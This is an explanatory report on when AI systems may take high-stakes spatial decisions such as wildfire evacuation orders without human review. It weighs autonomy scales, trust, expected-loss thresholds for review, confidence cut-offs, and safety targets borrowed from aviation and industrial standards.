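# AI that makes and carries out high-stakes spatial decisions without human review: the reliability and trust it requires

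## What counts as a spatial decision taken without human review

A spatial decision is a choice of action whose outcome depends on where things are. Examples include deciding which streets to evacuate, when to close a flood barrier, which ambulance to send, and how a car should cross a junction. People have long used maps and computers to help make these choices. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have also begun to build AI systems that can do much of the work themselves, from finding the data to proposing a response. A system connected to a siren or a barrier motor can also carry out the response. People use "without human review" to describe several different arrangements, and when it would be acceptable for a system to act this way, and how reliable it would first have to be, depend a good deal on which arrangement they mean.

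A geographic information system (GIS) joins data about locations with descriptions of what is there. It typically stores them as layers (roads, buildings, terrain) that an analyst can combine to answer a question. The first, the Canada GIS, ran on a mainframe in the 1960s and was used for land inventory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. A GIS agent combines the two and can take a request in plain language, plan an analysis, fetch the data and draw the map.

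### A wildfire, from first smoke to evacuation order

In a hypothetical county of 60,000 people, the emergency office has drawn 20 evacuation zones. At 2:10 on a windy afternoon, a camera on a ridge detects smoke, a satellite image confirms a hot spot and a weather station provides wind data. These steps are sensing. At 2:14, a model combines the fire's outline with wind, slope and vegetation and predicts that the front will reach Zone 7 in about ninety minutes. This step is analysis, because it produces a prediction but no instruction to act.

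At 2:16 the software compares possible responses and recommends evacuating Zones 6, 7 and 9 and sending everyone east. This recommendation involves judgements that the forecast did not, such as how much risk Zone 8 should bear to keep the eastern road clear. At 2:18 the duty officer reads the recommendation, checks the road closures and presses a button to approve it. The action comes at 2:19, when phones buzz and sirens sound.

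A forecast does not determine what order to give. *From Perception to Action* (Felicia, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a survey by staff of the company AtlasPro AI, criticizes earlier surveys of geospatial AI for treating the systems as producers of forecasts. Those surveys leave out how a forecast should trigger an action and how the action changes what the sensors pick up next. In the county, the order fills the eastern road with cars, and that traffic is an input to the next recommendation.

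Human review requires both that a person examine a recommendation before it takes effect and that they be able to stop or change it. The most obvious way to remove it is to delete the 2:18 step, so that the software sounds the sirens without anyone checking its recommendation.

Another design keeps the officer but sends the order after sixty seconds unless she presses "cancel". To judge three zones properly, she would need to look at the fire's edge, the wind and the roads, which takes her five minutes on a quiet day, and now she is also on the radio with a fire crew. She can veto the order but has no time to examine it, so the decision is made without human review, even though an organisation chart would show her overseeing it.

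The system may instead send the order and log it, and the officer reads the log at 2:25. She can withdraw the order, but several hundred cars are already on the road. Monitoring after the fact can cut an error short and help someone repair the software, but it can't prevent the first order.

In all three designs, the system carries out its chosen action without prior human review, even though people may watch or step in later. Writers on autonomous weapons have terms for some of these differences. A human "in the loop" must start the action, a human "on the loop" may abort it, and a human "out of the loop" plays no part. These terms are useful, but they don't specify how long a person has to intervene, so they can't distinguish a ten-minute veto window from a sixty-second one.

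Even a diligent officer with plenty of time reviews only the orders that the system proposes. If the software wrongly leaves out Zone 9, no request about it appears on her screen, and she would have to notice the absence herself. A decision not to warn someone is still a spatial decision, and it is the kind that approval steps are worst at catching.

Whether the officer's check is worth having is a separate question. The check takes minutes, and she can be wrong too. One can calculate the review threshold, which is the error probability below which the AI acting alone has the lower expected loss.

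### Three scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. The county officer's button, the countdown and the log closely match levels 5, 6 and 7 of that scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

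A single ladder can't describe a system that is highly automatic in one respect and not at all in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The county might automate sensing and analysis completely, automate the choice of zones only partly and leave the sending to a person. The model describes how work is divided between person and machine, to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to plot the fire herself and now approves a finished plan is doing a different job, perhaps one she has less practice at.

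Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels, based on the role that remains for the user.

| Level and user's role | What the user can do | The duty officer during the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Draws up the evacuation herself and asks for a spread forecast |
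| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks | Edits the draft plan and works out the routes herself |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but may have no way to take control directly | Mentions that a bridge is weak; the agent redraws the routes |
| 4. Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and clears obstacles | Presses "send" or refuses |
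| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the whole agent off | Watches the order go out |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. An agent that must consult someone before each step has low autonomy even if it is very capable, while a simple agent has high autonomy if it runs unattended on an easy task. A system's autonomy level therefore doesn't show how good the system is.

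Under their definition, a "user" can be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be a person, and a level 4 system may involve no human review. They worry that human approvers who lose interest will start approving actions without checking them, and that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. The only control at level 5 is an emergency switch that stops all of the agent's activity, so the county officer could halt a bad order for Zone 6 only by also shutting down the forecasts for the other nineteen zones.

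The same label can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, includes a scale on which the "consultant" is an AI that takes part only when a human invokes it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human and the agent leads. The compendium also repeats a 2025 claim that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. That claim is defensible only if it refers to general-purpose agents with no channel for human input. Some flood barriers and earthquake alert systems have for years taken one specific action without prior approval.

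*GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines Levels 0 to 5 of autonomous GIS, the scale most likely to mislead here. At Level 0, an analyst does everything by hand. A Level 1 system runs a procedure that a person has defined, and a Level 2 system writes the procedure itself, using data it is given. A Level 3 system can also find and prepare the data. A Level 4 system also evaluates its own results and adjusts the analysis to improve them. A Level 5 system also learns from past successes and failures and works without supervision.

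These levels describe only technical independence. Li and colleagues count it as human intervention when a person has to make up for a technical limitation, such as by correcting a failed map projection. If the person supplies missing context, such as a budget, they call it interaction, which doesn't lower the level. Their example of Level 5 is a system that predicts future flood risks and improves with practice. The scale doesn't cover who may act on such a prediction, for example by closing a flood barrier.

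The self-verification that Li and colleagues describe is also limited. The system checks whether each data operation ran correctly and gave a reasonable result, which they explicitly distinguish from agreement with the ground truth. A system could therefore pass all its own checks and still route 4,000 people over a bridge that closed last week.

The scales can even rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose the county's software has a simple rule that sounds the siren in Zone 7 when the thermometer on the ridge passes a set temperature. This fixed routine is Level 1 on the GIS scale, yet it acts without approval while the officer just observes. A Level 5 GIS, by contrast, might only answer her questions. A vendor who advertises a high GIS level is describing how much analyst labour the product saves, not whether its output should go out unread or what evidence an organisation should demand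 before granting it each further degree of authority.

### Trust, and three things people confuse with it

Drawing on research about trust between people, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Other researchers define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. A workable definition for high-stakes systems is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would harm them.

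Reliance is what people do with a system's output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because factors such as workload, self-confidence and time also affect behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but never have a moment to switch it on. In the wildfire example, the officer may deeply distrust the system and still rely on it, because the order goes out when the countdown ends, before she can stop it.

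Trustworthiness is what the system can actually do. Trust that exceeds it, which Lee and See call overtrust, leads people to rely on automation where they shouldn't. When trust falls short, people reject automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Acceptance is a third concept, people's agreement that a system should be in use at all, whether or not they use it themselves. A resident can accept automated evacuation orders as county policy but still ignore one sent to her phone.

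A shipping accident shows how all four differ. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to its GPS antenna had separated enough that the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change, and the main display looked the same. Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest until, the next day, it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

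The system became untrustworthy within the first hour, but the officers still trusted it and relied on the position it gave them, because nothing they were looking at had changed. Lee and See would say that their trust lacked temporal specificity, because it did not track moment-to-moment changes in what the system could do. Most of the 1,509 people aboard had no attitude to the GPS receiver. By buying a ticket they had accepted, at most, that the ship would be navigated somehow.

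### Why errors on a map behave differently

The Royal Majesty failed in a way that is typical of spatial systems, where many decisions use the same data layers and one bad input can make them all wrong. Suppose that each of the county's 20 zone decisions has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more decisions are wrong in the same fire is less than two in a million. Now suppose that every error comes from a single road layer, which is bad 1 per cent of the time and makes all 20 decisions wrong when it is. The average number of wrong decisions per fire is still 0.2, so accuracy averaged over zones is the same in both cases, but now all 20 decisions are wrong together in one fire in a hundred.

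Human review is also weaker when the reviewer relies on the same map data as the software. If a duty officer checks an evacuation plan against the road map the software used, the two will agree even if the map is wrong. A useful check needs a second source, such as a deputy reporting from a bridge on the route.

Spatial data also go out of date, and a map made from old data looks as sharp as one made from new data. A fire front that moves at 3 kilometres an hour is 2 kilometres past the edge shown in a forty-minute-old image. Systems that cover a wide area are especially vulnerable to outdated data. Felicia and colleagues place the boundary between local and wide-area systems at roughly 100 metres. Within that distance, a robot or car can sense its surroundings with its own cameras and lasers, while beyond it a system depends on satellites and sensor networks that other people run. They add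 that a system working at this larger scale cannot act on the environment directly. This is true of evacuations, where an order achieves nothing until residents receive it and choose to go, but a system can directly operate a motorised flood barrier.

Those residents are not users on any of the three scales. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the initial request, which in the county is the emergency office. The family in Zone 9 did not ask for the forecast, cannot see the log and cannot turn the system off. Mistakes about other people's streets also affect them, because a needless order for Zone 6 fills the road that Zone 9 needs.

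## Calculating when human review reduces harm and when it adds to it

The duty officer's check at 2:18 can stop a bad evacuation order. It also delays every good order while she reads it, and she will occasionally cancel one she should have sent. Review reduces harm overall only if the errors she catches would have done more harm than the delays and mistaken cancellations do. With rough estimates of each, we can compare them in a few lines of algebra.

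### The review threshold

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, and C the loss if the county carries out a wrong one. When the system acts alone, the expected loss per recommendation is pC.

With review, some wrong recommendations still get through. If the officer stops a share c of them (the catch rate), the rest cost p(1 − c)C on average. She also makes false overrides, which are rejections of correct recommendations. If she rejects a share f of the correct ones, at a loss of C' each, that adds (1 − p)fC'. Every recommendation, right or wrong, also costs d in delay and labour. Acting alone therefore has the lower expected loss when

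pC < p(1 − c)C + (1 − p)fC' + d

Moving the terms that contain p to the left and dividing gives

p < (fC' + d) / (cC + fC')

The right-hand side is the review threshold. Its numerator is the harm review would cause if the system never made a mistake, and its denominator is the rate at which the net benefit of review rises with the system's error rate.

The derivation assumes that a caught error causes only harm d, as if the right order went out the moment the officer rejected the wrong one. In practice, she has to find a better plan while the fire moves. If that adds further harm k each time, cC becomes c(C − k) and the threshold rises.

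Suppose that issuing a wrong order and cancelling a correct one each cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that the officer rejects 2 per cent of correct recommendations. The last two columns give the expected loss per recommendation for a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Situation | d | c | Review threshold | Loss acting alone | Loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fire, careful officer | 5 | 0.6 | 4.0% | 100 | 63 |
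| Fast fire, careful officer | 100 | 0.6 | 19.4% | 100 | 158 |
| Slow fire, inattentive officer | 5 | 0.1 | 20.8% | 100 | 113 |

False overrides account for most of the 4.0 per cent threshold. If an officer on a slow fire never cancelled a good order, the threshold would fall to 0.8 per cent, and the system acting alone would have the lower expected loss only if it were wrong less than once in 120 recommendations.

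The fast fire differs only in how much harm a delay does. Bonadonna et al. (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness and the economic impact of evacuation*, point out that the time people need to take in an order and act on it can make an evacuation significantly less effective, and the officer's review uses up some of the same limited time. Queues lengthen the delay. If all twenty zones need a decision and each takes her five minutes, the last order goes out after 100 minutes, ten minutes after the front is due to reach Zone 7. Once d exceeds cC (600 units for the careful officer), the threshold passes 100 per cent and review does net harm however bad the system is.

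The closest published version of this rule, in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), concerns software that reads financial documents. Under that version, review has the lower expected loss when it reduces the chance of an error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. Splitting the errors that remain after review into those the reviewer missed and those she introduced gives the threshold above for the case where C and C' are equal. Because the threshold depends on the loss, the review cost and the reviewer's skill, no single confidence cut-off suits every kind of decision.

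*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a stricter conclusion. Its model compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, and includes the effect of unreviewed errors on later actions. When the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78 per cent. The share falls to 8 per cent when the harm is four-fifths of the review cost, and to zero when the harm exceeds it.

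But that model assumes review never fails, and high stakes justify review only when the reviewer is accurate enough. If the county's system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an unreviewed order has an expected harm of 10 units, twice the 5 units lost by checking it, so under the model the officer should check every order. Once the calculation includes the errors she misses and the good orders she cancels, each reviewed order loses 28.8 units on average, nearly three times as much as an unreviewed one.

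### A high threshold can mean a weak check

Cutting the officer's catch rate from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 4.0 to 20.8 per cent, even though the software has not changed. If the software is wrong 15 per cent of the time, it loses 150 units per recommendation acting alone and 157 with the inattentive officer's review, so by the formula, removing her is better. With a careful officer, the loss would be 82. The threshold only compares two arrangements, so a system can do better than the alternative because the alternative is poor.

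This gives operators a bad incentive. A county can lower the officer's catch rate by giving her too many screens, then cite the higher threshold as grounds for removing her. Low catch rates are also plausible. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI agent's log of its steps missed small errors that had large effects.

The county therefore also needs a tolerable-risk target, the highest failure rate it will accept whether or not a person would do better. If it tolerates one wrong order in a hundred, a system that is wrong 15 per cent of the time misses the target with or without the inattentive officer's review. The county then has to improve the software or the review, or go back to planning evacuations by hand.

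*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also separates the two tests. Each of the software's critical error rates must stay under a fixed limit, and an organisation may choose the cut-off with the lowest expected loss only from those that meet these limits. If no cut-off meets them, the software does not qualify for automatic use, and the organisation may not loosen the cut-off after seeing the test errors.

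### Deciding whether to evacuate is a different calculation

The review threshold is easy to confuse with an older rule, the cost-loss model, for deciding whether to act at all. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather forecaster, credits this model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Under the model, a person should pay for protection against a possible event when the event's probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would avoid. If evacuating Zone 7 costs 100 units and would avoid a loss of 1,000, the county should evacuate when the chance of fire reaching the zone exceeds 10 per cent.

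The benefit of an action includes only the loss it can prevent. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the rule for actions that reduce a loss without removing it. An evacuation order doesn't stop houses from burning, so its benefit doesn't include the value of the houses.

Marzocchi and Woo (2009) applied the rule to Mount Vesuvius in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*. A public scheme offered families 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros per person, to move out of the zone most at risk. A long-term resident there has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied a willingness to pay about 860,000 euros to save a life, which they rounded down to 800,000. A three-month evacuation costs about 8,000 euros per person, a hundredth of that sum.

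The last input is the benefit of an evacuation, which Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, expressed as the proportion of evacuees who would owe their lives to it. If that is one in ten, the threshold probability for calling an evacuation is 0.01 divided by 0.10, or 10 per cent. A volcanologist may hesitate to evacuate a city at that probability. Marzocchi and Woo argue that scientists tend to wait for strong evidence because they don't want to be blamed for a false alarm, while someone living on the slope may find even a 5 per cent chance intolerable.

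The two thresholds use different probabilities. In the review threshold, p is the chance that the system chose the wrong response given what anyone could have known at the time, perhaps because it used an old fire outline or sent people towards a closed bridge. It is not the 85 per cent chance that the fire misses Zone 7, because evacuating the zone is still the right recommendation when the chance of fire is 15 per cent. A county that counted every needless evacuation as an error would conclude that a well-run system was wrong most of the time.

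A system can also fail because its designers set the action threshold badly. Dayan (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping*, tested three models that predict wildfire spread, using 2,783 map patches from the United States. With the customary cut-off, which flags a pixel when its fire probability reaches 50 per cent, the models flagged only 7, 39 and 72 per cent of the pixels that were on fire. Dayan then used separate calibration data to choose cut-offs intended to miss no more than 5 per cent of fire pixels. With these cut-offs, which were between 0.2 and 2.2 per cent, all three models flagged about 94 or 95 per cent of fire pixels. The weakest model had to flag 63 per cent of the map to do this, compared with about 15 per cent for the other two.

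If the probabilities are accurate, a cut-off of 0.2 per cent minimises expected loss only if a missed fire pixel is about 500 times as harmful as a needless warning. Elsewhere in the same study, Dayan assumes a ratio of five to one. The 95 per cent target determined the cut-off, and someone still has to decide whether the larger evacuation is justified.

### Acting alone only when confident

The county can have people check only some orders. Under selective autonomy, the system acts alone when its confidence is above a cut-off and refers all other orders to a person.

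The idea comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described an optimum rule under which a classifier declines to answer when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple case with two possible answers, a loss of 1 for a mistake and a loss of 0.2 for declining. The classifier answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, answers no when it is below 20 per cent, and declines in between. It doesn't have to distinguish 88 per cent from 96 per cent, because the decision would be the same.

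Chow took the probabilities as known. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener later gave the subject, by then called selective classification, a basis in learning theory, and Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to bound the error rate of deep neural networks on the cases they accept. Researchers describe the results in terms of coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk, its average loss on those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

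In a hypothetical example, 1,000 past recommendations from the county's system, 60 of them wrong, are ranked by confidence. The losses are based on the figures for a slow fire and a careful officer.

| Coverage (share sent without review) | Error rate among all those sent | Error rate in the group just added | Average loss per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 47.8 |
| 40% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 40.3 |
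| 70% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 38.4 |
| 90% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 43.3 |
| 100% | 6.0% | 31.0% | 60.0 |

Sending 70 per cent of the recommendations unread is the best of these choices. Raising coverage to 90 per cent adds 200 recommendations that are wrong 8 per cent of the time, and the officer would have reduced the loss on them. The average error rate at 90 per cent coverage is 3.2 per cent, still below the 4.0 per cent threshold. But the threshold applies to each recommendation, or at least to each group of similar ones, because the average can be below it even when one group needs review.

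Two systems with nearly the same overall accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and the other 29.6 per cent. A system needs less review when most of its errors are in the cases it is least confident about.

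Agents that take many steps make the review budget harder to calculate. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) models the burden of oversight as depending on how often a run passes through the kinds of decision that the operator has chosen to refer to a human. If an agent revises an evacuation plan six times, the officer may have to review it six times.

A system can also refer nearly every decision to a person. Dayan tried a version that labelled each pixel safe, evacuate or monitor, and sent the monitor pixels to human review. It labelled no pixel safe and sent between 85 and 96 per cent of the map to review. Dayan reports that this version caught all the fire, but it did so by sending every pixel outside the evacuation zone to a person.

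### When the stated confidence is wrong

Suppose the system reports a 2 per cent chance of error for a group of orders that are wrong 8 per cent of the time. The county sends them without review and loses 80 units per order on average, where review would have reduced the loss to about 55. The opposite mistake does less harm and is easier to notice. If the system reports 8 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, needless review adds about 13 units of loss per order, and the officer can see that she keeps approving the orders.

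In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate cut-off for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images. The cost-loss rule has the same weakness. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes that the simple form of the rule assumes a perfectly calibrated forecast, and assesses its predictions over a range of cut-offs and cost-loss ratios instead of applying the rule directly.

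For AI agents that work with maps and satellite images, the figures needed for this calculation mostly don't exist. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve benchmark studies and found none that asked the agents for their confidence or measured calibration. The figures would also have to cover the judgment the decision depends on, because a system may judge very well whether each pixel shows a road and still be badly overconfident about whether 4,000 people can leave by that road.

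Dayan's method, conformal risk control, does not need accurate probabilities because it chooses the cut-off from past cases with known outcomes, but it does assume that future fires will statistically resemble past ones. All of Dayan's data came from one collection of American wildfires, so a cut-off chosen from it might not hold in another country or after several years of drought.

### Losses that resist a price

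The formula adds minutes of delay to lives lost, so someone has to convert both to the same unit. Angelidis and colleagues argue that declining a request causes a delay of minutes, while a confident wrong map can kill people. That is a good reason to decline when there is plenty of time. In the fast fire, the delay also kills people, so the harm from delay and the harm from a wrong map have to be compared in numbers.

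The evacuation threshold in the Vesuvius calculation is sensitive to those numbers. Halving the value of a life raises it from 10 to 20 per cent. If that value is unchanged but twice as many evacuees would owe their lives to the order, the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two others that don't require a set penalty for declining a case. An operator can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and let the system handle as many cases as possible within it. Or the operator can fix the coverage, perhaps because staff can review only so many cases, and minimise the risk. Franc et al. prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which ranks cases by expected loss and declines those above a cutoff.

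In the county, capping selective risk at 2 per cent gives 70 per cent coverage. If the officer has time to review only a tenth of the recommendations, coverage has to be 90 per cent. That means sending the group with 8 per cent errors unread, which minimises expected loss only if each review adds at least 30 units of loss, rather than 5. Officials who refuse to put a figure on the harm from delay can work backwards from their cap to find the figure it implies. If they find that figure unacceptable, they need more reviewers.

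### Losses that fall on different people

A single value of C combines losses that fall on different people. If Zone 6 is evacuated needlessly, its residents lose a day's work, and the traffic may trap a family in Zone 9. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an evacuation with separate costs for the authority and the resident. Each weighs the danger against the disruption, and the resident decides whether to obey. Residents who have experienced false alarms may ignore the next order, so a needless evacuation may also cause harm in a later fire. Marzocchi and Woo add that a false alarm costs a visitor much less than a resident, whose livelihood may stop for months.

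Confidence cut-offs can widen such differences. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that decline cases when their confidence is low, using five sets of images and text where models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. Average accuracy improved as the models declined more cases. On a task that asked how two sentences relate, answering only the most confident half of cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 77 to 95 per cent in the second-worst group, but only from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst. On photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model declined more cases, because it was confident in many of its mistakes there.

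The same could happen with places. Four of the 400 most confident recommendations in the county's table are wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent. If 20 of the 400 concern Zone 9 and all four errors are among them, its residents face an error rate of 20 per cent while the county reports an overall rate of 1 per cent.

A spatial system always records which place a decision concerns, whereas group membership was hidden from the classifiers that Jones and colleagues mainly studied. The county can therefore calculate each zone's error rate and set a stricter cut-off where its maps are poor, although a quiet zone may take years to produce enough cases to calculate its rate. The county can also cap the risk to any one zone. Marzocchi and Woo describe a similar principle for dangerous jobs, where authorities limit the risk to individual workers whatever the economic gain.

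### When many places fail together

Expected loss is the same whether twenty mistakes happen in twenty separate fires or all in one. For an emergency office, twenty in one fire is much worse, because shelters fill and no neighbouring zone can help. If mistakes in the same fire double the loss per zone, C rises to 2,000 and the threshold for the careful officer on a slow fire falls from 4.0 to 2.0 per cent.

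But if the cause is a map that the officer also relies on, her catch rate drops too. With C at 2,000 and a catch rate of 0.1, the threshold rises to 11.4 per cent. Under the formula, the error rate must now be higher to justify her review, even though the situation has become more dangerous.

Models can make clustered mistakes even with good data. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) examined nine models that rate building damage and found that they rely on a building's surroundings. A model that rates a house partly by its street will probably misrate several houses on that street. Confidence cut-offs offer little protection if the misleading surroundings lead the model to assign high confidence to all of those ratings.

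Clustering also weakens statistical guarantees. Dayan's calibration pools pixels from many map patches and treats them as interchangeable, although neighbouring pixels tend to burn together. Dayan acknowledges that this formally violates the method's assumptions. The 95 per cent is an average over pooled pixels, so a model can meet it by doing very well on most fires while missing much of one. In one patch that Dayan illustrates, the calibrated cut-off caught only 83 per cent of the fire.

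When errors share a cause, checking the cause makes more sense than reading twenty orders. If a call to a deputy at the eastern bridge takes the same 5 units as reviewing one recommendation, that is a quarter of a unit for each of the twenty zones. The county could require such a call before sending any plan that routes several zones over the same bridge, regardless of the system's confidence.

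## Safety targets in other fields and the testing needed to show they are met

The county still has to decide how often it will tolerate a wrong evacuation order. Angelidis and colleagues propose a series of tests for AI agents in crisis mapping, but they let the emergency service that will use the agent set the pass marks. Aviation and industrial control have used numerical targets for decades, and their experience shows where such targets come from and how hard it is to demonstrate that a system meets a strict one.

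### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires failures on large aircraft to be rarer the worse their effects are. Its guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The acceptable probability of such a failure is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers may be a hundred times as frequent.

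The limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, so an aircraft with many of them has a higher total risk. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours when the limit was devised, and the objective was to get this below one. Dividing that objective by 100, a rough guess at the number of failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, gives a limit of one per billion flight hours for each condition.

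In addition to its numerical target, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and designers must assume that any one component will fail, however unlikely that is. A county that based all twenty evacuation orders on one road layer would break this rule even if the layer were faulty in only one of a million fires.

The FAA makes an exception for some equipment used to evacuate the cabin. Too many scenarios can lead to an evacuation for the agency to determine the probability of each, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. An emergency office with the same difficulty could also set specific requirements, such as two independent reports about a bridge before the software sends anyone over it.

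### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

Each level has a range of failures per demand for functions that a plant rarely needs, and a range of failures per hour for functions that it needs more often or continuously. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes "rarely" to mean at most once a year.

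| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

These ranges come from PR electronics, an equipment maker. Their strictest limits match the IEC's own text, under which nobody may claim that a single electronic safety system fails less often than once in 100,000 demands or once in a billion hours.

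Other accounts get the table wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, say SIL 4 requires a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but that is the lowest probability anyone may claim, not the maximum allowed. An older HSE text puts the lowest permissible claim at one in a million demands. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* prints the per-demand figures under the heading "per hour". Those hourly figures would allow a SIL 4 device running continuously to fail about once every fourteen months, whereas the real limit is 10,000 times stricter.

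The unit of a failure rate matters just as much for an evacuation system. If a fire threatens homes in the county once every five years, software that failed in every fire would fail only once in about 44,000 hours. A vendor could truthfully advertise failure in 0.002 per cent of operating hours, even though the failure rate per demand is 100 per cent.

For functions that are rarely needed, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* divides the tolerable rate of hazardous events by the rate of demands. If the county will accept one missed evacuation in 1,000 years and has a dangerous fire every five years, the software can fail in at most one fire in 200, which falls in SIL 2. The whole fire counts as one demand, because counting each zone separately would make the record look twenty times as long without adding twenty times the evidence.

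The software can also sound the sirens when there is no fire, at any hour of the year, so the county needs a second target that limits the rate of false evacuation orders. If the county tolerates one needless evacuation in ten years, the limit is about one per 88,000 hours. Software that drives a car can swerve needlessly or fail to brake at any moment, so rates per hour or per mile suit both errors.

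HSE assumes that people are much less reliable. In its planning figures, an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, though exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one in 100. If the county's sirens can't sound until the duty officer presses a button, the county cannot claim a failure rate below one in 100 for the whole chain, however good the software is. These figures come from industrial plants, so they are only a rough guide to how evacuation officers perform, but they show that keeping a person in the chain can rule out a strict target for acting on time.

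### Principles for choosing the number

The SIL table doesn't show which level a given function needs. IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable in a given context, based on society's current values. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this definition leaves out who must accept the risk. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, and people kept driving. The roads would therefore count as safe under the standard's definitions, even while the police campaigned to reduce the deaths. The same ambiguity would let the county treat a family's decision to stay in Zone 9 as consent to whatever its software does.

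English law requires employers to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Ladkin traces the phrase to Lord Asquith's judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which allows an employer to omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This differs from minimising expected loss, the rule used in the previous section. If a phone call to a deputy at the bridge takes 5 units of staff time and avoids 4 units of harm, minimising expected loss means not calling. Under ALARP the county should probably call anyway, because 5 is not grossly more than 4. But if the call delays a good order and people die during the delay, those deaths count as harm rather than cost, and ALARP gives no reason to prefer calling.

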